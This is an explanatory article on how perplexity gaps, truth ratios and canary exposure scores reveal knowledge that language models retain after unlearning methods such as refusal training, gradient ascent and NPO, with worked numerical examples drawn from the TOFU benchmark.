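# Perplexity gaps between true and false answers as evidence of what a language model retains after unlearning

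## What is machine unlearning, and why examine answers the model does not give?

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the data might be a private person's details or the text of a novel. An unlearning method adjusts the existing model, usually with brief further training, so that the developer does not have to build a new one without the unwanted data.

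Checking whether unlearning worked is difficult, because a model can stop giving an answer and still retain the information behind it. One check uses the probabilities from which the model generates text. An evaluator takes a true answer that the model should have forgotten, writes a false answer in the same form, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The difference, on a logarithmic scale, is the perplexity gap. Evaluators often treat a higher probability for the true answer as a sign that the model retains the knowledge.

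### Why people want data removed

Machine unlearning began as a response to privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) describes this as one of the most frequently exercised data protection rights. According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), by France's data protection authority, CNIL, the right applies to datasets and to any model from which someone could extract personal data, which generally includes large language models trained on public sources. However, a developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be erased from a large language model, because retraining costs so much. If a model built for insurers reveals the settlement of a customer's claim, the company must in principle find a remedy.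 Enforcement is also unsettled. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but a court later overturned the fine (Xu, Du and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2026).

Copyright holders have a related complaint. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about training on protected works. Two European courts considered in 2025 whether a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained no copy of the photographs at issue. Lemley and Cooper explain that the question is difficult because a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) store statistical relationships, so the model may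 reproduce a work on one attempt but not on the next. They expect courts to find a copy only where someone can easily extract the work, and they think that result is unsatisfying as policy. The legal dispute is therefore partly about information that a model retains but rarely outputs.

Some developers also want to remove dangerous knowledge. WMDP, a widely used test of this, consists of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security. Researchers count unlearning as successful when the model's accuracy on these questions falls.

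The obvious way to meet any of these demands is to delete the data and retrain the model. CNIL calls retraining the most effective remedy, but it is extremely expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. Training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year (Epoch AI, 2026), yet a single erasure request may concern only a few sentences. A developer can save some of this money by splitting the data into parts before the first training run and later retraining only the affected part. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) judges even this partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters. CNIL's fallback is a filter that blocks certain outputs, which leaves the data in the model.

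### The standard of success

Suppose a developer trains a model on a body of text and must later remove part of it. The part to remove is the forget set and the rest is the retain set. The original model is the one trained on both. Applying an unlearning method to it produces the unlearned model. The standard of comparison is a retain-only model, which the developer trains in the same way as the original but without the forget set. (Researchers also call this the "retain model" or the "retrained model".)

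On the classical definition, unlearning succeeds when the unlearned model is indistinguishable from a retain-only model, which is trained without the forget set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) formalises this by comparing distributions of models, because training involves random choices, such as the order of examples, and the same data can therefore yield many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the distribution of unlearned models equals the distribution of retain-only models. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions, measured on the models' weights or only on their behaviour, stays below a chosen tolerance.

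A retain-only model can still guess the answers to questions about the forget set, and some guesses will be right or nearly right. A model that refuses all such questions therefore differs from a retain-only model, even though it scores perfectly on any test that counts correct answers as failures. Yoon and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call unlearning is suppression or refusal and should be called that. They exclude WMDP from this definition of unlearning because hazardous knowledge does not correspond to a specified set of training texts, and without a forget set there is no retain-only model to compare with. Xu and colleagues use the term less strictly, and their survey covers a much wider range of removal requests, but they also hold that refusal alone does not establish removal.

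Practical tests have often relied on outputs anyway, because they are easy to collect. CNIL, for instance, recommends that developers query a model with carefully selected prompts to check whether it has retained someone's data. Such queries can prove that a model retains information, but they are much weaker evidence that it does not. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models that seemed to have forgotten under standard tests produced different results once the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

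### How a model assigns a probability to any answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To produce a reply, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so less likely tokens sometimes appear.

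The model computes the whole distribution at every step, whichever token the program then picks. That makes it possible to score an answer that the model would never produce. The evaluator supplies the answer instead of letting the model write it: first the question alone, to read off the probability of the answer's first token; then the question plus that first token, to read off the probability of the second; and so on to the end. For a question q and an answer a with n tokens, the probability of the answer is the product

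P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

This is the likelihood of the answer. It is almost never zero, because the last step of the computation usually gives every token some probability. An evaluator can therefore compare the likelihoods of any two answers, whether true, false or nonsensical. To do so, the evaluator needs access to the weights or to an interface that returns probabilities for text the evaluator chooses, and an ordinary chat window provides neither.

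Likelihoods shrink as answers get longer, since every further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one. Researchers therefore usually average over tokens. The log-perplexity of an answer is its average negative log-probability per token:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × ln P(a | q).

Perplexity is the exponential of this number. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A text whose tokens the model predicts with high probability has a perplexity close to 1.

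Log-perplexity is a good place to look for traces of training because ordinary training directly lowers it on the texts in the training set. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), evaluators who use perplexity to measure memory do so on the premise that firmly memorised knowledge yields lower perplexity. The premise is reasonable, but low perplexity can have other causes. For example, a common phrase has low perplexity even in a model that was never trained on the particular document containing it.

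### The TOFU data

Testing any of this properly requires a retain-only model. Outsiders usually cannot train one for a commercial system, even with the money, because the training data is secret. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by inventing the data. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 imaginary authors, 4,000 pairs in all.

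The researchers tried to keep the invented authors from resembling each other or anything the models already knew. Given a generic prompt at first, GPT-4 produced authors mostly born in the 1970s, with book titles full of "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". For the final version, the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and seeded the titles with words from real books in a range of genres.

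The researchers then trained two existing language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on the question-answer pairs. Training raised the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98 out of 1 for Llama, and from 0.44 to 0.87 for Phi. Llama's initial score was above zero mostly because any sensible sentence shares some words with the right answer. The models had clearly learned about the authors, and could only have done so from these question-answer pairs.

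In the benchmark, an unlearning method must remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and keep the others. A retain-only model takes little compute to make, because researchers can train the same starting model on just the remaining authors. The computation needed for unlearning must grow no faster than linearly with the size of the forget set, to mimic a company that must answer one person's request without processing most of its data. This control makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the models learned these facts in a brief last stage of training, whereas a real person's details would usually have entered during the long first stage, scattered among trillions of tokens.

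For each question, the data also includes a reworded true answer and several false answers written in the same form. Maini and colleagues use these answers to compute a truth ratio, which compares the likelihood of the false answers with that of the true one.

### A worked example

One of TOFU's questions asks what genre of books Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in. The true answer is historical fiction, and one false alternative is romance. In this hypothetical example, Montenegro is in the forget set, and a developer has used an unlearning method that trains the model to say it does not know. TOFU tests a method of this kind, with a hundred variants of the phrase. The numbers that follow are invented.

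Suppose the unlearned model gives the reply "I don't know" a probability of 0.9. This is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, so each token must have a probability of at least 0.9. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, will therefore produce this reply every time someone asks the question in the same words.

The evaluator now scores the two genres. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each genre is a complete answer of two tokens, with "Romance" split into "Rom" and "ance".

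| Answer | First token | Second token | Likelihood | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical Fiction (true) | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 2.76 | 15.8 |
| Romance (false) | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 3.80 | 44.7 |

The true and false answers together have less than half a percent of the probability. The rest goes to "I don't know", other refusals, other genres and other wordings. Yet the true answer is eight times as likely as the false one.

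Sampling would take many replies to reveal this, because the true genre would turn up about once in 250 replies and the false one about once in 2,000. A hundred replies would give an examiner roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing "Historical Fiction" at all, and a single correct reply could be mistaken for a lucky guess. Reading the probabilities directly takes one pass over each answer. Maini and colleagues warned of this kind of "illusion of forgetting", in which a model answers wrongly under greedy decoding while the probability of the answer it should have lost is unchanged. In the Montenegro example, the true answer may well have lost most of its probability, but it is still more likely than the false one.

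The meaning of that order depends on where it came from. Qiu and colleagues give the usual reasoning that, in theory, a model that lacks a piece of knowledge should show a negligible difference between the correct answer and incorrect ones. If so, a preference of 8 to 1 is a remnant of the forget set. But a model that was never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro would still have to spread its probability over genres, and it might favour historical fiction because the phrase is common in writing about novelists, or because the name is associated with a certain kind of book. Residual knowledge is information from the forget set that the unlearned model holds and a retain-only model lacks. The preference for the true genre is therefore evidence of residual knowledge only if a retain-only model would not show the same preference.

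## How is the gap between true and false answers calculated?

A secret chosen at random avoids the ambiguity of the Montenegro example, where some genres are likelier than others to begin with. A model may well give some nine-digit numbers, such as 123456789, more probability than most, but a number drawn at random is no more likely than any other to be one of them. If a trained model ranks the secret first among a billion candidates, it almost certainly does so because of its training data.

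### Exposure: the rank of a planted secret

Carlini, Liu and colleagues ran this test in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), six years before TOFU. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017", which they called a canary, to a small collection of financial news and trained a small language model on the collection. They then computed the perplexity of the sentence with every possible nine-digit number in that position. The sentence with the original number had the lowest perplexity.

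Low perplexity on the canary alone would be weak evidence that the model memorized it, because common wording also lowers perplexity. Comparing the canary's perplexity with that of alternatives is informative only if the alternatives have the same form and come from the same random process.

Their score, exposure, puts the rank on a logarithmic scale:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

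The formula for exposure comes from counting guesses. Someone guessing the secret without the model needs, on average, half as many guesses as there are candidates. Someone with the model can try the candidates in order of perplexity, and needs as many guesses as the secret's rank. Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the first number divided by the second, plus one to simplify the formula. Each extra point of exposure therefore halves the number of guesses needed with the model.

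A higher exposure means more memorisation. For a nine-digit number, exposure ranges from 0 to about 30, which the secret reaches at rank one. If training taught the model nothing about the secret, every rank would be equally likely, so half of such secrets would have an exposure of 1 or more, and about one in a thousand would reach 10. The maximum depends on the number of candidates, so an evaluator cannot directly compare the exposure of a nine-digit number with that of a four-digit code.

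Scoring a billion sentences is slow, so Carlini and colleagues offer two shortcuts. One is to score a random sample of candidates and see what fraction have a perplexity as low as the secret's. This fails for the best-memorised secrets, because the sample may contain no candidate with a perplexity that low. The other is to fit a skewed normal distribution to the sampled log-perplexities and calculate what fraction of it lies below the secret's value. An exposure estimated this way can exceed the maximum possible from an exact ranking, which helps to distinguish a secret whose perplexity is only slightly lower than every other candidate's from one whose perplexity is much lower.

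Exposure can detect memorization that the model's replies don't show. In the experiment with the planted number, the model ranked that number first, but greedy decoding from "The random number is" would have produced a wrong one, because the most likely next digit was 0 and the planted number begins with 2. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which puts it in about the top thousandth of candidates, but their extraction methods were still far from recovering it.

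In October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI used the same score in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They trained models to rewrite emails and attached an invented four-digit code to some of the senders. To score a code, they added up the log-probabilities of its tokens and ranked it against all 10,000 possibilities, so the maximum exposure was 13.29. They chose ranking because it can detect a slight increase in a code's likelihood even when the model's replies show no sign of memorisation. In one small model, codes that appeared eight times in training had a median exposure of 4, equivalent to a rank of about 625. Greedy decoding would almost never produce a code at that rank, yet the median for codes the model had not learned would be only 1. After sixteen appearances, exposure reached its maximum, and greedy decoding often reproduced the codes. Greedy decoding can still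 miss a code that ranks first overall if the code doesn't start with the most likely digit, so they report exact recovery separately.

In another experiment, on models that process images, the codes were longer and had nearly nine trillion possible values. Schwarzschild and colleagues ranked each code against 19,999 random decoys. A code that comes first ranks above all of those decoys, but many of the trillions of codes outside the sample might still rank above it.

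A rank also doesn't show the size of the lead. The planted number 281265017 had a log-perplexity of 14.63 bits (the total over all tokens, in base 2), and the runner-up, which differed from it in one digit, had 18.56. The planted number was therefore about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, but it would have had the same exposure however small its lead. Qiu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because token probabilities vary so widely that scores built on them can be unstable, while ranks are more evenly spread. They describe exposure as a "rank-based variant of the Truth Ratio", the score that TOFU introduced.

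A true answer's rank is enough on its own only when there are many candidates. With five false alternatives, there are only six possible ranks, and the true answer would come first about one time in six even if the model had retained nothing relevant. An evaluator therefore also needs the size of the perplexity gap between the true answer and the false ones.

### TOFU's truth ratio

Nobody can list every sentence that might answer a question about an author's genre, and the sentences would not be equally plausible if someone did. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the true answer with a handful of false ones. For a question q, the truth ratio is

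R = average of P(false answer | q)^(1/m) over the false answers ÷ P(true answer | q)^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens in the true answer and m the number in each false answer. The ratio is low when the model favours the truth.

The true answer in this formula is a paraphrase. The answer in the training data is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Training raised the probability of that exact wording, so a model might give the sentence a high likelihood because it had memorised the phrasing. GPT-4 reworded the answer as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction." It then wrote five false alternatives that change the fact but keep the new template, such as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance", so that none of the sentences benefits from familiar wording. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide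 the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality, TOFU's comparison of an unlearned model with a retain-only one, depends heavily on whether the evaluator scores the original or the paraphrase.

Averaging over five false answers makes the result depend less on any one of them. A single false answer may be unusually probable for reasons unrelated to Montenegro, or unusually improbable because it is an odd thing to write.

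The exponents correct for answer length, as averaging over tokens does in log-perplexity. Raising the likelihood of an n-token answer to the power 1/n gives the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

When answers differ in length, normalisation can make the less likely one look more likely. Suppose the true answer is a single token with a probability of 0.01. The false answer is a three-token name, and its tokens have probabilities of 0.002, 0.9 and 0.9, because the rest of the name is easy to predict once it has begun. As a whole, the true answer is about six times as likely. But its perplexity is 100, and the false answer's is only about 8.5 because the two easy tokens pull the average down, so the model appears to favour the false answer. TOFU's full-sentence answers reduce this problem, because one or two extra tokens change the average less in a long sentence.

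### From the ratio to the gap

The truth ratio and the perplexity gap are two ways of writing the same comparison. An answer's perplexity (PPL) equals P^(−1/n), so its length-normalised likelihood is one divided by its perplexity. With a single false alternative, the truth ratio becomes

R = PPL(true) ÷ PPL(false),

and its negative logarithm is

−ln R = ln PPL(false) − ln PPL(true) = perplexity gap.

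For the two genres in the Montenegro example, the truth ratio is 15.8 ÷ 44.7, or 0.35, and the gap is 1.04. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a gap of zero, and a ratio above 1 gives a negative gap, which means the model favours the false answer.

When there are several false answers, the result depends on how the evaluator averages them. Maini and colleagues define R with the arithmetic mean. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean under the same name, as do *Replay What Matters* (2026) and *EvoMU* (2026). With the geometric mean, −ln R equals the average of the separate perplexity gaps. The arithmetic mean gives more weight to the most likely false answer and never produces a larger gap than the geometric mean.

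The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean of the false answers can change the truth ratio, R, considerably for the same model and question. Suppose the true answer has a normalised likelihood of 0.30, one false alternative also has 0.30, and the other four have 0.05 each. The arithmetic mean of the false answers is 0.10, so R is 0.33 and the gap is 1.10. The geometric mean is 0.07, so R is 0.24 and the gap is 1.43. The arithmetic mean suits an evaluator who worries that the model cannot tell the truth from its closest rival, and the geometric mean suits one who wants the typical gap.

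### Which direction is which

Published scores called "truth ratio" differ in what a higher value means, even within one benchmark. On the forget set, Maini and colleagues report R itself, and a higher value is better because it means a weaker preference for the truth. On the retain set, and on questions about real authors and general facts, they report max(0, 1 − R), where a higher value means that the model still prefers the correct answers.

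Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework for comparing unlearning methods and metrics, changed the formula so that a high score would always mean more knowledge. They divide the probability of the true paraphrase by the sum of its probability and that of a false alternative:

score = p(true) ÷ (p(true) + p(false)).

If both probabilities are length-normalised, the score equals 1 ÷ (1 + R). A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a score near 1 means a strong preference for the truth.

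Another version takes the smaller of R and 1/R. Dorna and colleagues attribute it to TOFU and call it "privacy-oriented", although the TOFU paper defines the forget-set score as plain R. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) adopts it to keep the result between zero and one. The score is 1 when the model has no preference and falls towards zero as the preference grows in either direction, so a model that favours the truth by two to one and a model that favours the falsehood by two to one both score 0.5. An evaluator who sees only this number cannot tell whether knowledge survived unlearning or the method over-unlearned, making the true answer less likely than it would be under a retain-only model.

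The two-sided form is also easy to misread. Chytas and Singh (2026) give the formula in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* and say that a lower value indicates better unlearning. On the forget set, this is backwards in the most important case, because a model that had forgotten nothing and strongly favoured the truth would score close to zero. Their comparison of unlearning methods is unaffected because it uses other measures on the forget set.

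Definitions of perplexity differ too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, write it as exp(−log p(y|x)), which is one over the likelihood of the whole answer, with no division by the number of tokens. A low value still suggests more knowledge, but the difference between two answers on a logarithmic scale is then the total difference over all their tokens. Carlini and colleagues also use totals, which does no harm for canaries because every candidate has the same format. For ordinary sentences, totals favour the shorter answer.

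### An example with two different tokens

Suppose a true answer and a false answer are each ten tokens long and differ only in the two tokens that name the fact. For simplicity, suppose also that the other eight tokens have the same probabilities in both answers. Each of the two differing tokens is about twenty times as probable in the true answer as its counterpart in the false one. That is a difference of about 3 nats for each of these tokens (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), or about 6 nats in total.

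Every score in the table compares the same two answers. The full true answer is e⁶, or about 403, times as likely as the full false one. Dividing the difference of 6 nats by ten tokens to normalise for length gives a perplexity gap of 0.6. The truth ratio is e^(−0.6), or 0.55.

| Score | Value in the example | Value with no preference | A high value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood difference, whole answer | 6 | 0 | more knowledge |
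| Perplexity gap | 0.6 | 0 | more knowledge |
| Truth ratio R | 0.55 | 1 | less knowledge |
| max(0, 1 − R) | 0.45 | 0 | more knowledge |
| min(R, 1/R) | 0.55 | 1 | a weaker preference, in either direction |
| p(true) ÷ (p(true) + p(false)), length-normalised | 0.65 | 0.5 | more knowledge |

The formula gives 0.65 with length normalisation, which could be read as a slight lean towards the truth, and 0.998 without it, which looks like near certainty. Both numbers are correct, but 0.65 describes the average token, and most of the tokens in these answers carry no information about the fact.

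### How shared wording dilutes the signal

When the two answers have the same length and differ only in the tokens that name the fact, the perplexity gap is

gap = (number of fact tokens ÷ number of tokens in the answer) × average difference per fact token.

In the example, the gap is 2/10 × 3 = 0.6. If the same two tokens were in a forty-token sentence, the gap would shrink to 0.15 and the truth ratio would rise to 0.86, close to the value for a model with no preference. If they were the whole answer, the gap would be 3 and the truth ratio 0.05. In all three cases, the model gives the true answer 403 times the probability of the false one.

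A low gap can mean weak knowledge or wordy answers, because wording shared by the true and false answers dilutes the gap. Comparing gaps between questions therefore requires checking how long the answers are. Comparing two models on the same question is safer, because the shared wording dilutes both gaps equally if the models split text into tokens in the same way. If one model splits the shared words into more tokens, its gap will be smaller for the same preference for the true answer.

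Shared opening words are useful when comparing the total log-probabilities of whole answers, because their contribution cancels. In "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", everything before the genre is the same in the true and false versions. An unlearned model that nearly always replies "I don't know" gives the opening word "Carmen" a very low probability, but this lowers both totals equally, so the difference between them comes from the genre and whatever follows it.

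With length normalisation, the loss (negative log-probability) on the shared wording cancels only if the two answers have the same number of tokens. Suppose the shared wording takes eight tokens and has a total loss of 20 nats. The true fact adds two tokens and the false fact adds one, and each fact adds 2 nats. Both answers then total 22 nats, so they are equally likely. But the average loss per token is 2.2 nats for the ten-token true answer and 2.44 for the nine-token false one, a gap of 0.24 in favour of the truth that comes entirely from the difference in length. Unlearning can enlarge this error if it trains the model to refuse, because that makes the shared opening less likely and so increases the loss being averaged. If the false answer were the longer one, the same error would hide a real advantage for the true answer.

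Scoring only the tokens that name the fact avoids this problem. Canary tests do this by design. The candidate codes in the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues share an output format and differ only in their digits, so the format cannot make one code more likely than another. For ordinary answers, an evaluator can give the model the shared opening and compare the log-probabilities of the words where the two versions differ. In the ten-token example, this recovers the full 6 nats.

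Researchers have met the same problem in other parts of unlearning. Dorna and colleagues warn that on TOFU's wordy answers, scores based on overlapping words may be high even when a model reproduces the template without the fact. Qiu and colleagues describe a score for generated text that compares only the key entities, such as names, which a language model picks out. They also note that much of the text in a typical forget set is irrelevant to the knowledge developers want to remove, so some unlearning methods train on only the important tokens or give them extra weight.

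An evaluator has to judge which words in an answer state the fact, and in some answers no short phrase contains it. One TOFU question is about what is next in the career of an invented author, Raven Marais. The two-sentence answer is that Marais will keep experimenting and is interested in exploring cinematic narratives from various cultural perspectives. A false version could change almost any phrase in it. For such answers, an evaluator has to either score the whole text and accept a diluted gap, or rewrite the question so that a few words can answer it.

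## Why can a model still favour the true answer after it stops giving it?

The gap shrinks only when the true answer loses probability relative to the false ones, and most unlearning methods do not train for that. A method may instead teach the model to refuse, or make one wording of the true answer less likely. Either can stop the model giving the true answer while leaving it more probable than the false ones.

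### Refusal training

The refusal method that Maini and colleagues tested on TOFU minimises the sum of two ordinary training losses, one on the retain set and one on forget-set questions paired with replies such as "I don't know". The objective includes neither the true answers to those questions nor the false ones.

Suppose the original model almost never refused, and that after training refusals take a share r of the probability. If all other answers shrink in proportion, each keeps a fraction 1 − r of its old probability, and the fraction cancels:

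P_new(true) ÷ P_new(false) = [(1 − r) × P_old(true)] ÷ [(1 − r) × P_old(false)] = P_old(true) ÷ P_old(false).

The invented numbers for Carmen Montenegro fit this pattern. If the original model gave historical fiction a probability of 0.8 and romance 0.1, and refusals then took up 99.5% of the total probability, the two genres would fall to the example's 0.004 and 0.0005, still a ratio of 8 to 1. Because both answers have two tokens, the shrinkage adds the same 2.65 to each log-perplexity, and the perplexity gap stays at 1.04.

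Real training doesn't necessarily reduce every answer's probability by the same proportion, but the assumption is plausible for full-sentence answers. A refusal and an answer usually differ from the first word. Refusal training makes the model unlikely to begin with "Carmen", but the genre comes only after "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is", and none of the refusal examples contains that opening. The loss therefore doesn't directly train the choice between historical fiction and romance, though that choice can still change because the same weights produce every prediction.

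Answers that begin with the fact are different, because training the model to refuse may remove some of its preference for the truth before refusals become the most likely response. The model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A training step that favours "I", the start of a refusal, as the first token also lowers the score of every competing token in proportion to its current probability. If the true answer's first token is the most probable competitor, its score falls the most.

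Experiments suggest that refusal training often leaves the facts in place. In preliminary tests, *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) found that this training tended to build only a superficial link between certain patterns in the question and the words "I don't know". *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) combined a refusal method with one that acts on the model's attention. On the TOFU task of forgetting 20 authors, this raised the score for forgetting from 61 to above 80 without harming the model's other abilities. The attention method evidently removed something that refusal training had left. According to *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a model that processes images may decline an open question after refusal training and still pick the correct option from a list.

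### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent adjusts a model's weights to raise the loss on a text, the reverse of ordinary training. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) used it to make language models forget specific passages. The training objective adds up the loss on every token in the passage, so a person's name gets the same weight as the word "the".

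That matters because a true answer shares much of its wording with the false alternatives, and shared wording cancels out of the comparison. The earlier pair of ten-token answers share eight tokens and have a gap of 0.6. If gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of each shared token by 2 nats, both answers become almost nine million times less likely and the gap is still 0.6. If it instead lowers each of the two true fact tokens by 1.5 nats and leaves the false ones unchanged, the true answer becomes only 20 times less likely, but the gap halves to 0.3. A large fall in the likelihood of the true answer is therefore poor evidence that the gap has closed.

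Gradient ascent may also suppress the wrong tokens first. According to *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), it pushes down a token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A firmly memorised name with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while a connecting word with a probability of 0.5 gets fifty times as much. The push grows as the probability falls, so training continues to suppress tokens that are already very unlikely. In the paper's experiments, the model's loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps and its output turned to noise.

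One remedy is to train only on the tokens that carry the fact. The theory in *Unlearning What Matters* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that these tokens drive forgetting and that the rest contribute mostly noise. In the sentence "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", Chen and colleagues suppress only the name. They also sum the loss over its tokens instead of averaging it, so that a long name does not dilute the effect. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) train on only the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase, reasoning that the later tokens merely follow from the earlier ones.

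Another remedy, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In TOFU, answers about the retained authors are phrased much like answers about the forgotten ones, so training on the retain set should restore the probability of the shared wording while gradient ascent continues to lower the probability of the forgotten facts.

### Negative preference optimisation

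Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed a loss that stops pushing once an answer has become unlikely. For each forget-set answer, the loss is

(2/β) × ln(1 + (P_new ÷ P_old)^β),

where P_old is the answer's likelihood under the original model, P_new is its likelihood under the model in training, and β is a positive setting. Each training step equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by the weight

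2 × P_new^β ÷ (P_new^β + P_old^β).

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) multiplies the gradient for each answer by a weight that starts at 1. With β = 0.5, the weight falls to about 0.02 once the answer is 10,000 times less likely than it was at the start. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classification model, the parameters drift logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO and linearly under gradient ascent. NPO is therefore much less likely to wreck the model.

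Because the weight depends on the likelihood of the whole answer, it can shrink before training narrows the gap. Suppose training lowers each of the eight shared tokens in the ten-token example by 1.15 nats and leaves the fact tokens unchanged. The answer is then about 10,000 times less likely, and the weight has dropped to 2%. Training has nearly stopped, but the model still favours the true answer as much as before.

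A retain loss can also help. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that giving it more weight, up to a point, improved both forget quality and the model's other abilities. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the sentence templates while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes a familiar sentence with the wrong name in it. Weighted gradient ascent more directly targets what the model still remembers by weighting each token by its current probability, so it keeps lowering the probability of a fact that is still likely after the words around it have become improbable.

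Zhai and colleagues compared several methods for making a model forget ten TOFU authors. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B. The middle column is the share of tokens in the trained answers that the model predicts correctly from the words before them. A higher truth ratio means the model favours the true answer less.

| Model | Tokens predicted correctly | Truth ratio on the forget set |
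|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Gradient difference | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| NPO | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Retain-only | 0.67 | 0.67 |

NPO came close to the retain-only model on both measures, so it can remove much of the preference. After gradient difference, the model predicted fewer of the trained tokens than the retain-only model did, but its truth ratio had moved less than halfway from the original model's value to the retain-only model's. Gradient difference also badly damaged the model, reducing its fluency score from 0.86 to 0.23. On Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, gradient difference matched the retain-only truth ratio, but the model still predicted more of the trained tokens than the retain-only model did. The choice of method alone is therefore a weak predictor of how much of the gap remains.

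### Where the lost probability goes

Gradient ascent and NPO both lower the probability of the true answer without specifying what should replace it. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so any probability the true token loses must go to other tokens.

Suppose that after "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is", a model gives "Historical" a probability of 0.90, "Period" 0.05 and "Romance" 0.01. If training cuts the probability of "Historical" to zero and the other probabilities grow in proportion, each becomes ten times as large, so "Period" rises to 0.5 and "Romance" to 0.1. The model will then write "Period fiction", which states the same fact, and "Period" is still five times as likely as "Romance".

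Gradient ascent can even strengthen a model's preference for the true answer. Each step raises the score of every token except the one being unlearned, in proportion to the token's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains most. In a model that has learned a fact, that alternative is often another way of stating the fact.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this the squeezing effect and tested for it on TOFU with a small Llama model. They generated varied responses from the original model and sorted them by likelihood into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. A language model rated how closely each response matched the original answer in meaning. The most likely responses matched best. After NPO, the model's replies scored only slightly below that top group and well above the replies of a retain-only model.

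They also tracked the likelihood of each group during unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO both began by making the top group more likely. Gradient ascent later lowered that group's likelihood as well, as the model broke down, but under NPO it stayed high.

One question in their tests was which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original model gave the trained answer, that the author typically writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO reduced the length-normalised probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." The truth ratio also still favoured the true answer, by the equivalent of a perplexity gap of about 0.4, down from about 1.0. English is an easy guess for any author, so the comparison with the retain-only model is much better evidence than this one reply.

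An evaluator who scores a paraphrase may therefore find that the gap has survived, or even grown, although the trained sentence has become very improbable. Li and colleagues address this by training against the model's own most confident responses as well as the original answer, and the likelihood of both fell throughout training. Zhai and colleagues instead pull the scores of the most likely tokens towards a common value, which acts directly on the preference for the true answer, at least if the false alternative is among those tokens. Training the model on invented false answers makes those answers more probable, which can close the gap for them but leave it open for other false answers.

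### Disturbing the model's internal representations

Some methods do not train on the probabilities of answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of a model to the next. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes one part of the loss as steering the activations for unwanted text in random directions, and another as holding the activations for harmless text in place.

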